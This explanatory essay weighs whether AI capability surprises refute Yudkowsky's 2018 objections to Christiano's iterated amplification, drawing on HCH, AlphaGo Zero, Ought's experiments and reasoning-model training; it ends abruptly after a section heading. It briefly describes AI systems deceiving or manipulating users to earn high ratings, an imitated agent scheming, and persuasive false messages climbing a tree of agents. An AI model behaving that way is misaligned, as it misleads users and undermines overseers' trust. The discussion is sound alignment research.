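# Using capability surprises to test pessimistic arguments about alignment

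## Background: how an AI ability can bear on an argument about alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Some researchers expect every current approach to fail, and part of their case rests on claims that a system built in a certain way could never learn to do a certain thing. Such a claim can be disproved if a system built that way later learns to do it.

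One such claim concerns advanced mathematics. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) criticised a plan for building strong and safe AI out of many weak but trustworthy agents. He imagined agents that each work for one day and get as far as algebra. He could not see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses second derivatives, unless they were operating a machine whose reasoning none of them followed. If he was right, the plan would not work. AI has since done far more advanced mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

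An AI system's proof of even a very hard theorem isn't enough to refute Yudkowsky's 2018 argument. His premise was about systems built in one particular way, and his conclusion was about their safety. The proof doesn't show how the system acquired its ability or what other goals it might have.

Capability is what a system can do when given a task. Alignment is whether the system pursues what its developers or users intend. A system can be aligned but not very capable, or very capable but misaligned. A capability surprise is an ability that appears even though people had argued or forecast that it was impossible, unlikely or much further off.

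Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote a bestselling book on AI and extinction with Nate Soares. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the book's first year. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIRI's scientists expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI in 2018, led the approach that Yudkowsky was criticising. It uses each new aligned AI to build a slightly smarter one, according to LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* page.

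### Iterated distillation and amplification

A bootstrapped system is one that its developers improve by training it on the work of earlier or weaker versions of itself, or of combinations of those versions. In Christiano's method, iterated distillation and amplification, the combination includes a person. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) develops this method for a system that answers questions.

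The process starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X, whose answers are random. H takes a question, breaks it into sub-questions, gives these to several copies of X, and combines their answers into a final answer. This step is called amplification, because H with helpers should do better than one helper alone. In the next step, distillation, the developers train X to predict the group's final answer directly from the question. The new X is fast and, if the training goes well, nearly as good as the group it imitates. H then works with copies of the new X, the group improves again, and the cycle repeats. Because human time is scarce, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it helps generate the answers that X trains on.

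One task in the paper's experiments amounts to a card puzzle. A machine rearranges 64 cards in the same way on every pass, and the question is where the card in position 7 ends up after 40 passes. H can only look up what a single pass does to any position, so H splits the question in two. H first asks where the card in position 7 will be after 20 passes. If a copy of X answers 31, H then asks where a card in position 31 will be after another 20. The answer to this second question is also the answer to the original one.

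Each half is an easier question of the same kind, though still too hard for an untrained X. Without help, H can work out two or three passes by looking up single passes one after another, and X learns those first. With that X as a helper, H can work out four to seven passes (seven is three, then three more, then one lookup), and X learns those next. The following rounds cover 8 to 15 passes, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63, which includes the original 40. After five rounds, X can answer the original question without splitting it, and H has never done anything harder than halve a number and look up a single pass. In the real training runs these stages overlap, but the order is the same.

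Across five puzzles of this sort, Christiano and colleagues found that X learned almost as quickly as a model they trained on the correct answers. The direct method used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, with roughly twice the computation per question. This is decent evidence that the loop can stay stable when nobody supplies the answers to the hard questions. It provides no evidence about people, because a hand-written program stood in for H. The puzzles were also well suited to the method, since each had a known way of splitting and the lookups at the bottom always returned correct answers.

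Christiano and his co-authors had messier questions in mind, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H might ask the copies to compare the designs' usefulness, cost and risks. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the question about construction splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. There is no table of true answers to these questions. It takes a decade to see how the transit system turns out, and somebody has to decide how much a cost today matters against a cost in thirty years. The standard for a good answer exists only in how H splits questions and weighs the replies, and X is supposed to learn that standard as it becomes competent.

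### HCH, the idealised limit

If the cycle runs for many rounds and nothing goes wrong, X comes to approximate an enormous team of copies of H. The ideal version of that team is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes explained HCH as a model of what a good answer is, namely the answer a human would give if they could ask copies of themselves sub-questions, and those copies could ask further copies, and so on.

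Each round of the training loop adds a level to the tree. If the first X contributes nothing, then after one round X imitates H working alone, and after two it imitates H with helpers who each resemble H working alone. The tree grows quickly: with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day per person, it contains about 1.1 billion days of human work.

Nobody can build HCH, and even in theory it only works if the sub-questions get smaller on the way down. If every copy passes the question along unchanged, the tree grows forever and no one does any work. HCH is useful because it gives Christiano's scheme a definite target. It also gives critics a specific claim to question, since a model that faithfully imitates the tree can't give better answers than the tree. They can argue about whether a billion person-days of short, separate shifts add up to deep expertise without knowing anything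 about neural networks.

However, the trained model contains no such tree. Distillation trains X to match the group's answers, but discards the procedure that produced them, and Christiano and colleagues note that X may solve a problem in a totally different way. This flexibility makes X efficient, but it also means that trusting the group's reasoning isn't automatically a reason to trust X.

### Self-play and the external check

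The standard comparison is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. It became stronger than any human player without studying human games.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes how it improves. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of possible continuations, using the network to steer the search towards promising lines. The search usually selects a much stronger move than the network's first guess. The search is the amplification step, with an algorithm in place of H. The program plays a whole game against itself this way. The distillation step then trains the network to make first guesses closer to the moves the search selected,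 so the next search starts from better guesses.

For each position, training reduces the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

In the first term, *v* is the network's forecast of the result and *z* is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the middle term, **p** is the network's set of move probabilities and **π** is the set produced by the search, so this term rewards the network for agreeing with the search. The last term only keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large.

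The program learns mostly from its own improved judgement, but the rules of Go determine *z*, the result of the finished game. A network that has trained itself into a bad style of play loses. The result is therefore an external check, a test of success that does not depend on the judgement of the system in training. A proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid, can play the same role in mathematics.

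With that check in place, the loop is very effective. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Its network alone, playing its first guess without search, rated 3,055, so amplification was adding more than 2,000 points at the end of training. The program that beat the European champion in 2015 rated 3,144 with the help of search. Distillation had therefore trained the new network to play nearly as well without search as that earlier program did with it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied a more general form of the method to chess and shogi.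 The program was given only the rules of each game and reached superhuman play within 24 hours.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for his strategy. The two are similar, but his scheme has no equivalent of *z*, the game's actual result. When the post reappeared in 2019, the commenter Charlie Steiner pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, whereas a model learning to predict a person's answers gets no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of why he ran the puzzle experiments.

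Go also makes it easy to forget about alignment. As Alex Mennen (2018) observed in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, people tend to measure a Go program on a single scale. They only want it to win, so playing better is the same as doing what its makers intend. But an assistant that plans a transit system can get better at planning while drifting from what the city wants. Christiano hoped for a gentler kind of amplification than AlphaGo Zero's, closer to letting a well-meaning agent think for longer. He didn't think AlphaGo Zero's own search would be safe if someone gave it a simple goal in the real world.

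### Why safety researchers wanted bootstrapping

Developers can only train a system on a task if they can tell good performance from bad. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Christiano and Dario Amodei, sorts tasks by how developers can judge performance. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge a short piece of work. But no single person can judge whether a plan for defending a large computer network is sound in every detail, and the tasks people most want powerful AI to do tend to be like this.

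Developers usually train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want. They might train it to maximise the satisfaction that users report, in the belief that satisfied users are well served. A capable system may then score better by deceiving users, or manipulating them into high ratings, than by serving them. Training a system to imitate people avoids much of this danger, since it gives the system little incentive to do anything a person wouldn't. But the system then stays about as capable as the people it copies.

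Bootstrapping was supposed to escape that choice. In the simplest version, the learner, X, would only imitate a group made up of H and copies of the previous model, and this group would become more able with each round. For many important applications, Christiano and colleagues suspected that developers would instead learn a reward function from the group and train X to maximise it. In both versions the group would set the standard, so an unaided person would never have to supervise something vastly cleverer than themselves. The previous model would be nearly as strong as the new one, and the developers would already have reason to trust it. In a reply included in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano laid out the plan much like a proof by induction. Developers would build weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds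 ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat the process.

The induction depends mainly on two claims. The first is that training X on the group's work preserves what the group was trying to do. The second is that the group is more able than its members at every level, without relying on methods its members can't vouch for. In support of the second, Christiano and colleagues pointed to human organisations, which often far outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of X wouldn't have. They also required only a small improvement, since ten copies that do slightly better than one, however inefficiently, still give X something to learn from. As Christiano acknowledged to Yudkowsky, "Amplification only works if we can improve capability without doing unaligned optimization." He thought their disagreement came down to how far thinking can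 be divided into parts.

Neither camp has conceded. In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, debated scalable oversight on stage. Scalable oversight covers methods of supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to judge unaided. According to *Transcript*, gustaf's (2026) record of the event, Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions cannot align superhuman AI, and Irving raised his hand to signal strong disagreement.

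## The 2018 argument that many weak agents cannot add up to an aligned expert

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that a system like Christiano's could never manage. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky named the invention of Hessian-free optimisation by agents that each work for only one day. The agents are clever, but they start out knowing only arithmetic and get no further than algebra before their day ends.

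Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error fastest. A second-order method also uses the curvature of the error, which is described by a table called the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of weights. For a million weights, the table would have a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation gets much of the benefit of the table without writing it down. It calculates only how the slope changes along one chosen direction at a time, then combines the results into a good step.

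Yudkowsky picked Hessian-free optimisation, which he admitted nobody used any more by 2018, because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone who has never studied calculus use it in an engineering design. Such a person can partly understand second derivatives by thinking about acceleration. Yudkowsky thought that only someone who understood calculus would be likely to invent a similar metaphor for Hessian-free optimisation.

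Getting from algebra to this method requires derivatives, functions of many variables, matrices and techniques for solving very large systems of equations. An agent that makes a little progress can leave notes for the next, but the next agent also starts out knowing only arithmetic and may need its whole day to understand the notes.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The argument would be much weaker if the agents lived longer. Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things". But he understood the plan to rule out long lives, because the developers need many recorded examples of the agents at work and couldn't collect enough if each took a month. He also understood that the early agents would be less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who each had only a day "ever gets to the point of inventing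 fire or the wheel".

His next premise was that an agent's good intentions apply only to things the agent understands. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room's replies are fluent, but the person understands none of them. Yudkowsky argued that even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use it to order the dish they want, because they don't know which symbols are about food.

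Yudkowsky thought Christiano's groups might be like this. He pressed Christiano to describe a group as it is before distillation compresses it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for a day and pass around other people's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps fair.

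Decent staff don't solve the problem, even if each of them is allowed to break a rule whenever conscience demands it. A clerk who adds two columns of numbers and phones the total to another clerk can't tell whether the sum is for a vaccine or a weapon.

These premises leave Christiano with a dilemma. If the agents work only with ideas they understand, their intentions can guide the work, but the group can't get far past what someone can learn in a day. If they follow instructions blindly, the group can do much more, but the agents' intentions no longer guide the work.

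People can run computations that they don't understand. At Ought, a non-profit that set out to test ideas like Christiano's, Derek Elkins built a program that records how a person answers questions and reuses the steps. He used it to work through two tiny expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any program (Ought, 2018). The recorded steps were enough for the software to evaluate every later expression on its own, including some that loop forever. A clerk following the same steps on paper could in principle run any program without knowing what it was for.

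Yudkowsky asked how a crowd of one-day agents could produce Hessian-free optimisation "without just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI". A Turing machine is a simple rule-following device that can carry out any computation, and AGI is artificial general intelligence. He didn't claim that the agents could never produce the method. If his argument works, it rules out their inventing it while their own understanding still steers the result.

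He also considered whether the group could become clever by evolving. A big enough group might behave like a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps whichever variants score best, with the agents' approval as the score. He expected such a system to learn to manipulate the agents, who would be much less intelligent than the whole system and easy to fool.

### Limits on amplification and imitation

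The comparison with AlphaGo didn't reassure Yudkowsky, because the rules of Go determine who wins each game. He contrasted it with a hypothetical network that feeds its own state back into itself and whose Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 passes, runs the second network for another 200, and repeats the process. If the original network stops improving at some point, the scheme does too, because no outside result corrects the moves it settles on.

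Amplifying people would then work only if people who think for long enough become very wise. Christiano accepted this and agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He was content with that limit because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time.

Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could build the agents safely. The agents would imitate people, and he thought it was harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. A Go program that copies the nineteenth-century master Shusaku so well that no scholar can tell the difference is harder to build than one that beats him. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. On this view, an AI that could imitate a person perfectly for a whole day would already be more capable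 than that person, and the developers would have to trust it before amplification began.

If the imitation is looser, the copy may lose the good intentions that were the reason for copying the original. Tests on the copy's work don't rule this out, because it is easier to check that a program does what someone wanted than to check that it does nothing else. Yudkowsky called this difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem.

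Christiano had once suggested training a great many different predictors and discarding those that failed when the developers compared them with real people. Yudkowsky objected that a million predictors would require a million times as much computation. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown was unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold one would almost certainly make the plan fail. By 2018 he had become pessimistic about that technique, and he wasn't counting on perfect imitation either. He wanted copies that could be much less intelligent than the original, and make many mistakes, without becoming harmful. A smarter overseer would examine both their reasoning and their output.

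Yudkowsky hedged much of this argument. He warned that he was criticising his own "potentially straw misunderstanding" of the plan. He wrote that it was "not at all obvious to me" that one-day agents could form a much smarter agent whose work they understood. Overall, he complained that he couldn't find a version of the plan in which all the parts worked at once. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, but concluded, "I just don't think it works in the present state."

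He still thought that the objections, taken together, meant nobody could get a powerful aligned AI this way without already having an aligned superintelligence. He added, "But who knows what further insights may really bring?"

### Christiano's replies

Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, but he had never argued that a system of good parts must be good. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens," he wrote in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. In his view, a system becomes harmful when something in it selects for harmful results, as when a website paid by the click selects for misleading headlines. On this account, the clerk's ignorance is dangerous only if something is pushing the work towards weapons. If the developers can build a group without such pressures, it matters much less that nobody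 in it understands the whole task.

A commenter objected that the pressures clearly exist, since even ordinary employees pursue their own ends at their employers' expense. Christiano answered that removing the pressures was his goal and that he hadn't claimed to have done it. Several worried him. The people in the group might deliberately use optimisation they couldn't align in order to be competitive. Some ideas might spread through the group because they were catchy, and an imitated person might start scheming, either at random or in unusual situations. He thought there were plausible approaches to all of these problems.

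Another commenter wondered whether ordinary companies escape the dilemma. Companies make things that no single employee could make or fully understand, and they misbehave only moderately, perhaps because the executives roughly know what each department is doing. This is a good reason to doubt that full understanding and blind obedience are the only options. An executive can know that a division makes pumps, and what the pumps are for, without being able to design one. But the top agent in Yudkowsky's test is in a worse position than the executive, because it would need some grasp of what a training method does before it could supervise the copies designing one.

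Christiano thought the quickest way to settle the matter was to "actually run the experiment". Inventing new algorithms such as Hessian-free optimisation was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he hoped that he and Yudkowsky could find simpler tasks on which their intuitions differed and test those.

### How short a shift can be

The argument continued in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, where one reader proposed the harder task of working out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. The reader thought this needed at least the equivalent of a year's work by a competent scientist. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists with a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist with a year.

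The reader conceded that they probably could, but was much more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. A trillion ten-minute shifts come to about 19 million years of work, compared with about 1,900 years for a hundred thousand week-long shifts, but catching up takes a larger share of a short shift. A scientist with a week might spend a day or two learning what earlier scientists found out and still have several days to add to it. Nobody can absorb the state of a difficult field in ten minutes. The reader thought that even ten million ten-minute scientists couldn't replace a single one with a week, unless they acted as "human transistors", which is the same idea as Yudkowsky's blind bureaucracy.

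Christiano replied that no individual needs to hold all the knowledge. If a theory says that reality is the only thing that satisfies both condition A and condition B, one person can be responsible for A and another for B. He asked what exactly people can do with knowledge held by one person that they couldn't do if it were spread across many.

Christiano gave one of the better answers himself, crediting it to Wei Dai, a regular critic of his proposals. People have some skills they can't explain. A fluent translator knows a great deal about both languages that they can't put into words, and they can use it only by reading whole sentences of the kind they learned from. If the group divides a sentence among its members word by word, that knowledge is lost. Christiano agreed that amplification can't recover such a skill except by learning it again from scratch. He accepted this because he wanted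 the group to find a good way of learning from data, which it could then use to relearn what it needed. He still had to show that people without the skill could find one.

Another commenter argued that the state of a hard problem is often too large to pass on. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, a single table holds everything the next worker needs. The state is usually larger in creative science and engineering, where the researcher has in mind the current idea, the ideas that failed, and a sense of which directions looked promising. A scientist could spend a week digesting all this, run out of time, and hand over to a successor who spends the next week doing the same. The commenter also suspected that problems with a compact state are simple enough for people to understand anyway, and so are the least likely to involve hidden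 harmful optimisation.

Christiano planned to spread the state over a large number of agents, and he said it was an open question whether this would work. Inefficiency bothered him less than it bothered the commenter, because developers never have to run the full tree of agents. In each round of training they run only a few, and the trained model takes the place of the rest. He wanted examples of knowledge that could not be divided among agents. Yudkowsky had once offered calculus as an example, and Christiano replied that "anything you can formalize can't possibly have this character", since people can write down a formal theory and divide up the pieces. Intuition only helps them reach conclusions faster than they could by working through the formal steps.

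This is a strong reply about capability, and it covers Hessian-free optimisation, which is entirely formal mathematics. But it returns to the other side of the dilemma, because people who manipulate formal symbols may not know what those manipulations accomplish. Christiano himself asked how they would notice that a theory they were using to make predictions had become a harmful optimiser. He thought they could, since a harmful optimiser has to think about how to subvert the system, and a group could divide up the work of inspecting those thoughts. Whether that work can be divided this way is as uncertain as anything else in the exchange.

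Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting as human transistors. If they could, he expected good demonstrations "within something like 1-2 years". Demonstrations on hard tasks would be partial. Ordinary people would stand in for some branches of the tree of subtasks, and challengers would choose which branches the group had to work out in full.

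Two years later, when asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, Christiano said he thought they had not. He saw reasonable progress on easier questions, including some in physics, but called it "much slower than I had hoped". He said most of what he had learned from the delay was about people, institutions and getting things done. That may be right, but as in 2018, no one had passed Yudkowsky's test or made a serious attempt and failed.

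### Ought's experiments

Most of the evidence from people comes from Ought, which studied factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains this as breaking thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. The guiding picture is a tree much like HCH, in which each person has 15 minutes and can call on 100 fast copies of themselves.

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Participants mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, by splitting them into sub-questions, usually with 90 seconds per piece of work. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" on this evidence, and expected the same people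 could learn to solve such questions reliably. It also warned that the experiments had probably not reached the problem's core difficulty.

A second experiment, Relay, came closer to Yudkowsky's set-up. Ben Goldhaber gave participants mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each person worked for ten minutes and then left their notes and code to a successor. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they solved four of the 40 problems they tried, in 281 attempts that took about 47 hours.

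This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an average of seven shifts per problem is only 70 minutes of work, including time spent catching up. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, so it's hard to know how much of the failure to blame on the relay. The relay's specific problems are still informative. Participants needed several attempts to learn to leave things in good order for the next person, and they couldn't be sure that a stranger hadn't left a bug in the code. On one puzzle, a single wrong line remained at the end of a chain of 41 players.

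In 2019, Ought stopped asking people to solve problems in pieces and had them judge answers in pieces instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku, and that solving anything interesting in pieces had turned out to need enormous trees of subtasks. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to pass off a wrong answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and whenever the experts disagreed on an answer, another judge had to settle it by the same method.

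The trees grew large here too, and in an extreme case 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without answering the original question. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but they didn't. By October 2019 it had not shown that the method worked reliably. It had also begun to automate the splitting with GPT-2, an early language model. One system split multi-part factual questions, searched Google for each part and got about 30% of the questions right. On estimation problems, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model split the problem the way a human did only 15% of the time.

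The most careful of these experiments used Roger Ebert film reviews. For each review, an expert who had read it wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false and built a case for it from sub-claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against the case. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim was accepted only if every step passed. Ought (2020) analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 of these arguments, with the results below. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

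| What the judges saw, one step at a time | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, so judges who saw only fragments extracted some information. But Ought chose the rules for combining their estimates after seeing the data, and separately for each row. When it tried two other rules on the deepest arguments, accuracy fell to 0.59 and 0.55. Ought also could not tell whether the deeper arguments really did better than the shallower ones, which is the most important comparison for a scheme that depends on deep trees.

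The mistakes look like small versions of the problems from the comment thread. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seems to support the claim. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the text and the expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. In another review, a paragraph praised a film, though no single sentence in it did. Ought hoped that larger trees would capture such cases. Ought's list of projects includes no later experiment of this kind with people, and the entries from 2022 are tools for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model.

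None of these experiments tested the alignment half of Yudkowsky's dilemma, because the participants already understood film reviews and school-level English, and nobody asked them to build up an expertise that none of them had. The experiments do show that dividing up the work is inefficient even when every piece is easy to understand.

### Wentworth's objection from ordinary organisations

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew a much harsher conclusion in what he called a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions. He thought the Relay results were exactly what anyone with experience of a large company would have predicted. A participant had told him that people spent their shifts catching up and repeating each other's work, until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one go.

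Wentworth's main evidence was economic. He gave the example of a business owner who doesn't know contract law and hires a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to get a much better contract than the two would together. Product designers and engineers have the same problem. Firms have had strong reasons to solve it for centuries, but he saw no good general solution. He accepted that some work can be divided well, as on a production line, but thought an alignment plan that relied on dividing up problems would only work if nearly all of them could be divided.

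Wei Dai doubted that the lesson applies to copies of one person, because economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to people's conflicting interests, and copies would have far fewer conflicts. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. He also described how a tree of well-meaning copies could go wrong. An agent far down the tree ignores its question and sends back a message claiming that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the message is persuasive enough, each level passes it on, whether or not it is true. With enough agents, the most persuasive messages reach the top. Christiano had already listed this tendency for catchy ideas to spread among his worries.

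Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a human organisation has to teach its procedures to each new employee, so an elaborate procedure requires more training with every hire. If every member of the group is a copy of one model, the developers only have to teach the procedure once. Wentworth accepted this point, and said that if the plan's advantage over human institutions depended on this difference, testing the plan on people should be a high priority.

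## Whether today's bootstrapped systems refute the 2018 argument

While Ought was testing divided work on people, AI developers were moving towards a different kind of bootstrapping, which has worked far better. Most of the systems that now prove theorems and write software are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of thought before they answer. They learn from their own attempts and can do mathematics well beyond algebra. Whether they refute Yudkowsky's argument depends on how closely their training resembles the scheme he criticised.

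### How developers train a reasoning model

The leading companies publish little about their current methods, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described the basic recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including textbooks, research papers and computer code. The developers give this model a problem whose answer they know, and the model writes a group of attempts, say 16, each of which may be thousands of words long. A program then marks each attempt, comparing the final answer with an answer key in mathematics and running the code against tests in programming.

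In the simplest case, an attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares it with the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the words of an attempt more likely when *A* is positive and less likely when it is negative. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem.

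DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with one attempt at each. After thousands of rounds of this training, it solved 71.0%, though DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's attempts grew longer and it began rechecking its own steps. DeepSeek later had a trained model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, and included them in the data for a new training run on the base model.

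Today's bootstrapped systems contain both halves of Christiano's loop. Sixteen long attempts checked by a grader produce the right answer more often than one attempt does, which is a form of amplification. Changing the weights so that a single attempt does better next time is distillation. These systems differ from Christiano's loop in who does the judging and when.

| | Christiano's scheme | AlphaGo Zero | Reasoning models |
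|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A person works with copies of the model | A search simulates 1,600 continuations | The model writes many long attempts |
| Distillation | The model learns to predict the group's answer | The network learns the search's moves and the game's result | Successful attempts become more likely |
| What decides success | The person's own way of splitting and weighing | The rules of Go | An answer key, a set of tests or a proof checker |

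Christiano's scheme uses a person's judgement every time someone splits a question. The grader for a reasoning model typically checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

The starting points also differ. Yudkowsky's agents began their day knowing only arithmetic. A base model's training data covers derivatives and matrices, and very probably Hessian-free optimisation itself, which the computer scientist James Martens applied to deep networks in 2010.

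### Loops with and without an outside judge

Yudkowsky never denied that a loop like this could produce great ability. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he accepted that AlphaGo improves and credited its "crisp formal loss function". He contrasted it with a Go network trained only to jump ahead to its own later states, whose only measure of how well it is playing is "whatever opinion it converges to". DeepSeek's model is like AlphaGo because an answer key determines whether its answers are correct, just as the rules of Go determine who wins.

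*TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) comes close to the second case. It trained models without an answer key or any other outside judge, rewarding each attempt for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. One model's score on the AIME more than doubled, exceeding what a simple vote among the original model's answers had achieved. But the method relies on the majority usually being right, because training reinforces the majority's answer even when it is wrong.

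Shafayat and colleagues, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), ran a similar loop for longer. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on correct answers. Then its performance collapsed because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earns the maximum reward for agreement. So in his example, Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about the early rounds but roughly right about what happens if nobody ever checks the answers.

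OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 are harder to classify. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. One of the manuscripts shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing region. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial product.

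OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, so outsiders can see little of how the model reached the others. If OpenAI trained the model roughly as DeepSeek trained its own, on problems that a program can grade, then it too belongs in the same category as AlphaGo.

Yet only about 45% of the papers came with code for the proof checker Lean when OpenAI released them, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *"…and the proof is checked in Lean"* (2026). The rest had no computer check. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, over a sign error. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier mathematics. Those 17 papers are about 2% of the total. Readers will probably find more errors, since few people can referee a new 60-page proof quickly. Even so, the model's skill seems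 to have extended to proofs that no program was checking. The Go comparison wouldn't have led anyone to expect that, because the rules of Go cover every position a network plays.

### Large teams of agents

In September 2026, OpenAI used a team of agents that looks more like Christiano's crowd. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settles a question about 90 years old. The work took 10,000 agents and 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of work in total, though no agent ran for more than four days.

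This is good evidence against the view that short-lived workers can't do deep mathematics together, but poor evidence about Yudkowsky's agents, who were supposed to be ignorant as well as short-lived. OpenAI's agents were copies of a model that already knew more mathematics than any one person, so they didn't need to teach each other calculus. The proof also came with a Lean version, which allowed it to be checked independently of the agents.

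### Formalised knowledge and separately checked files

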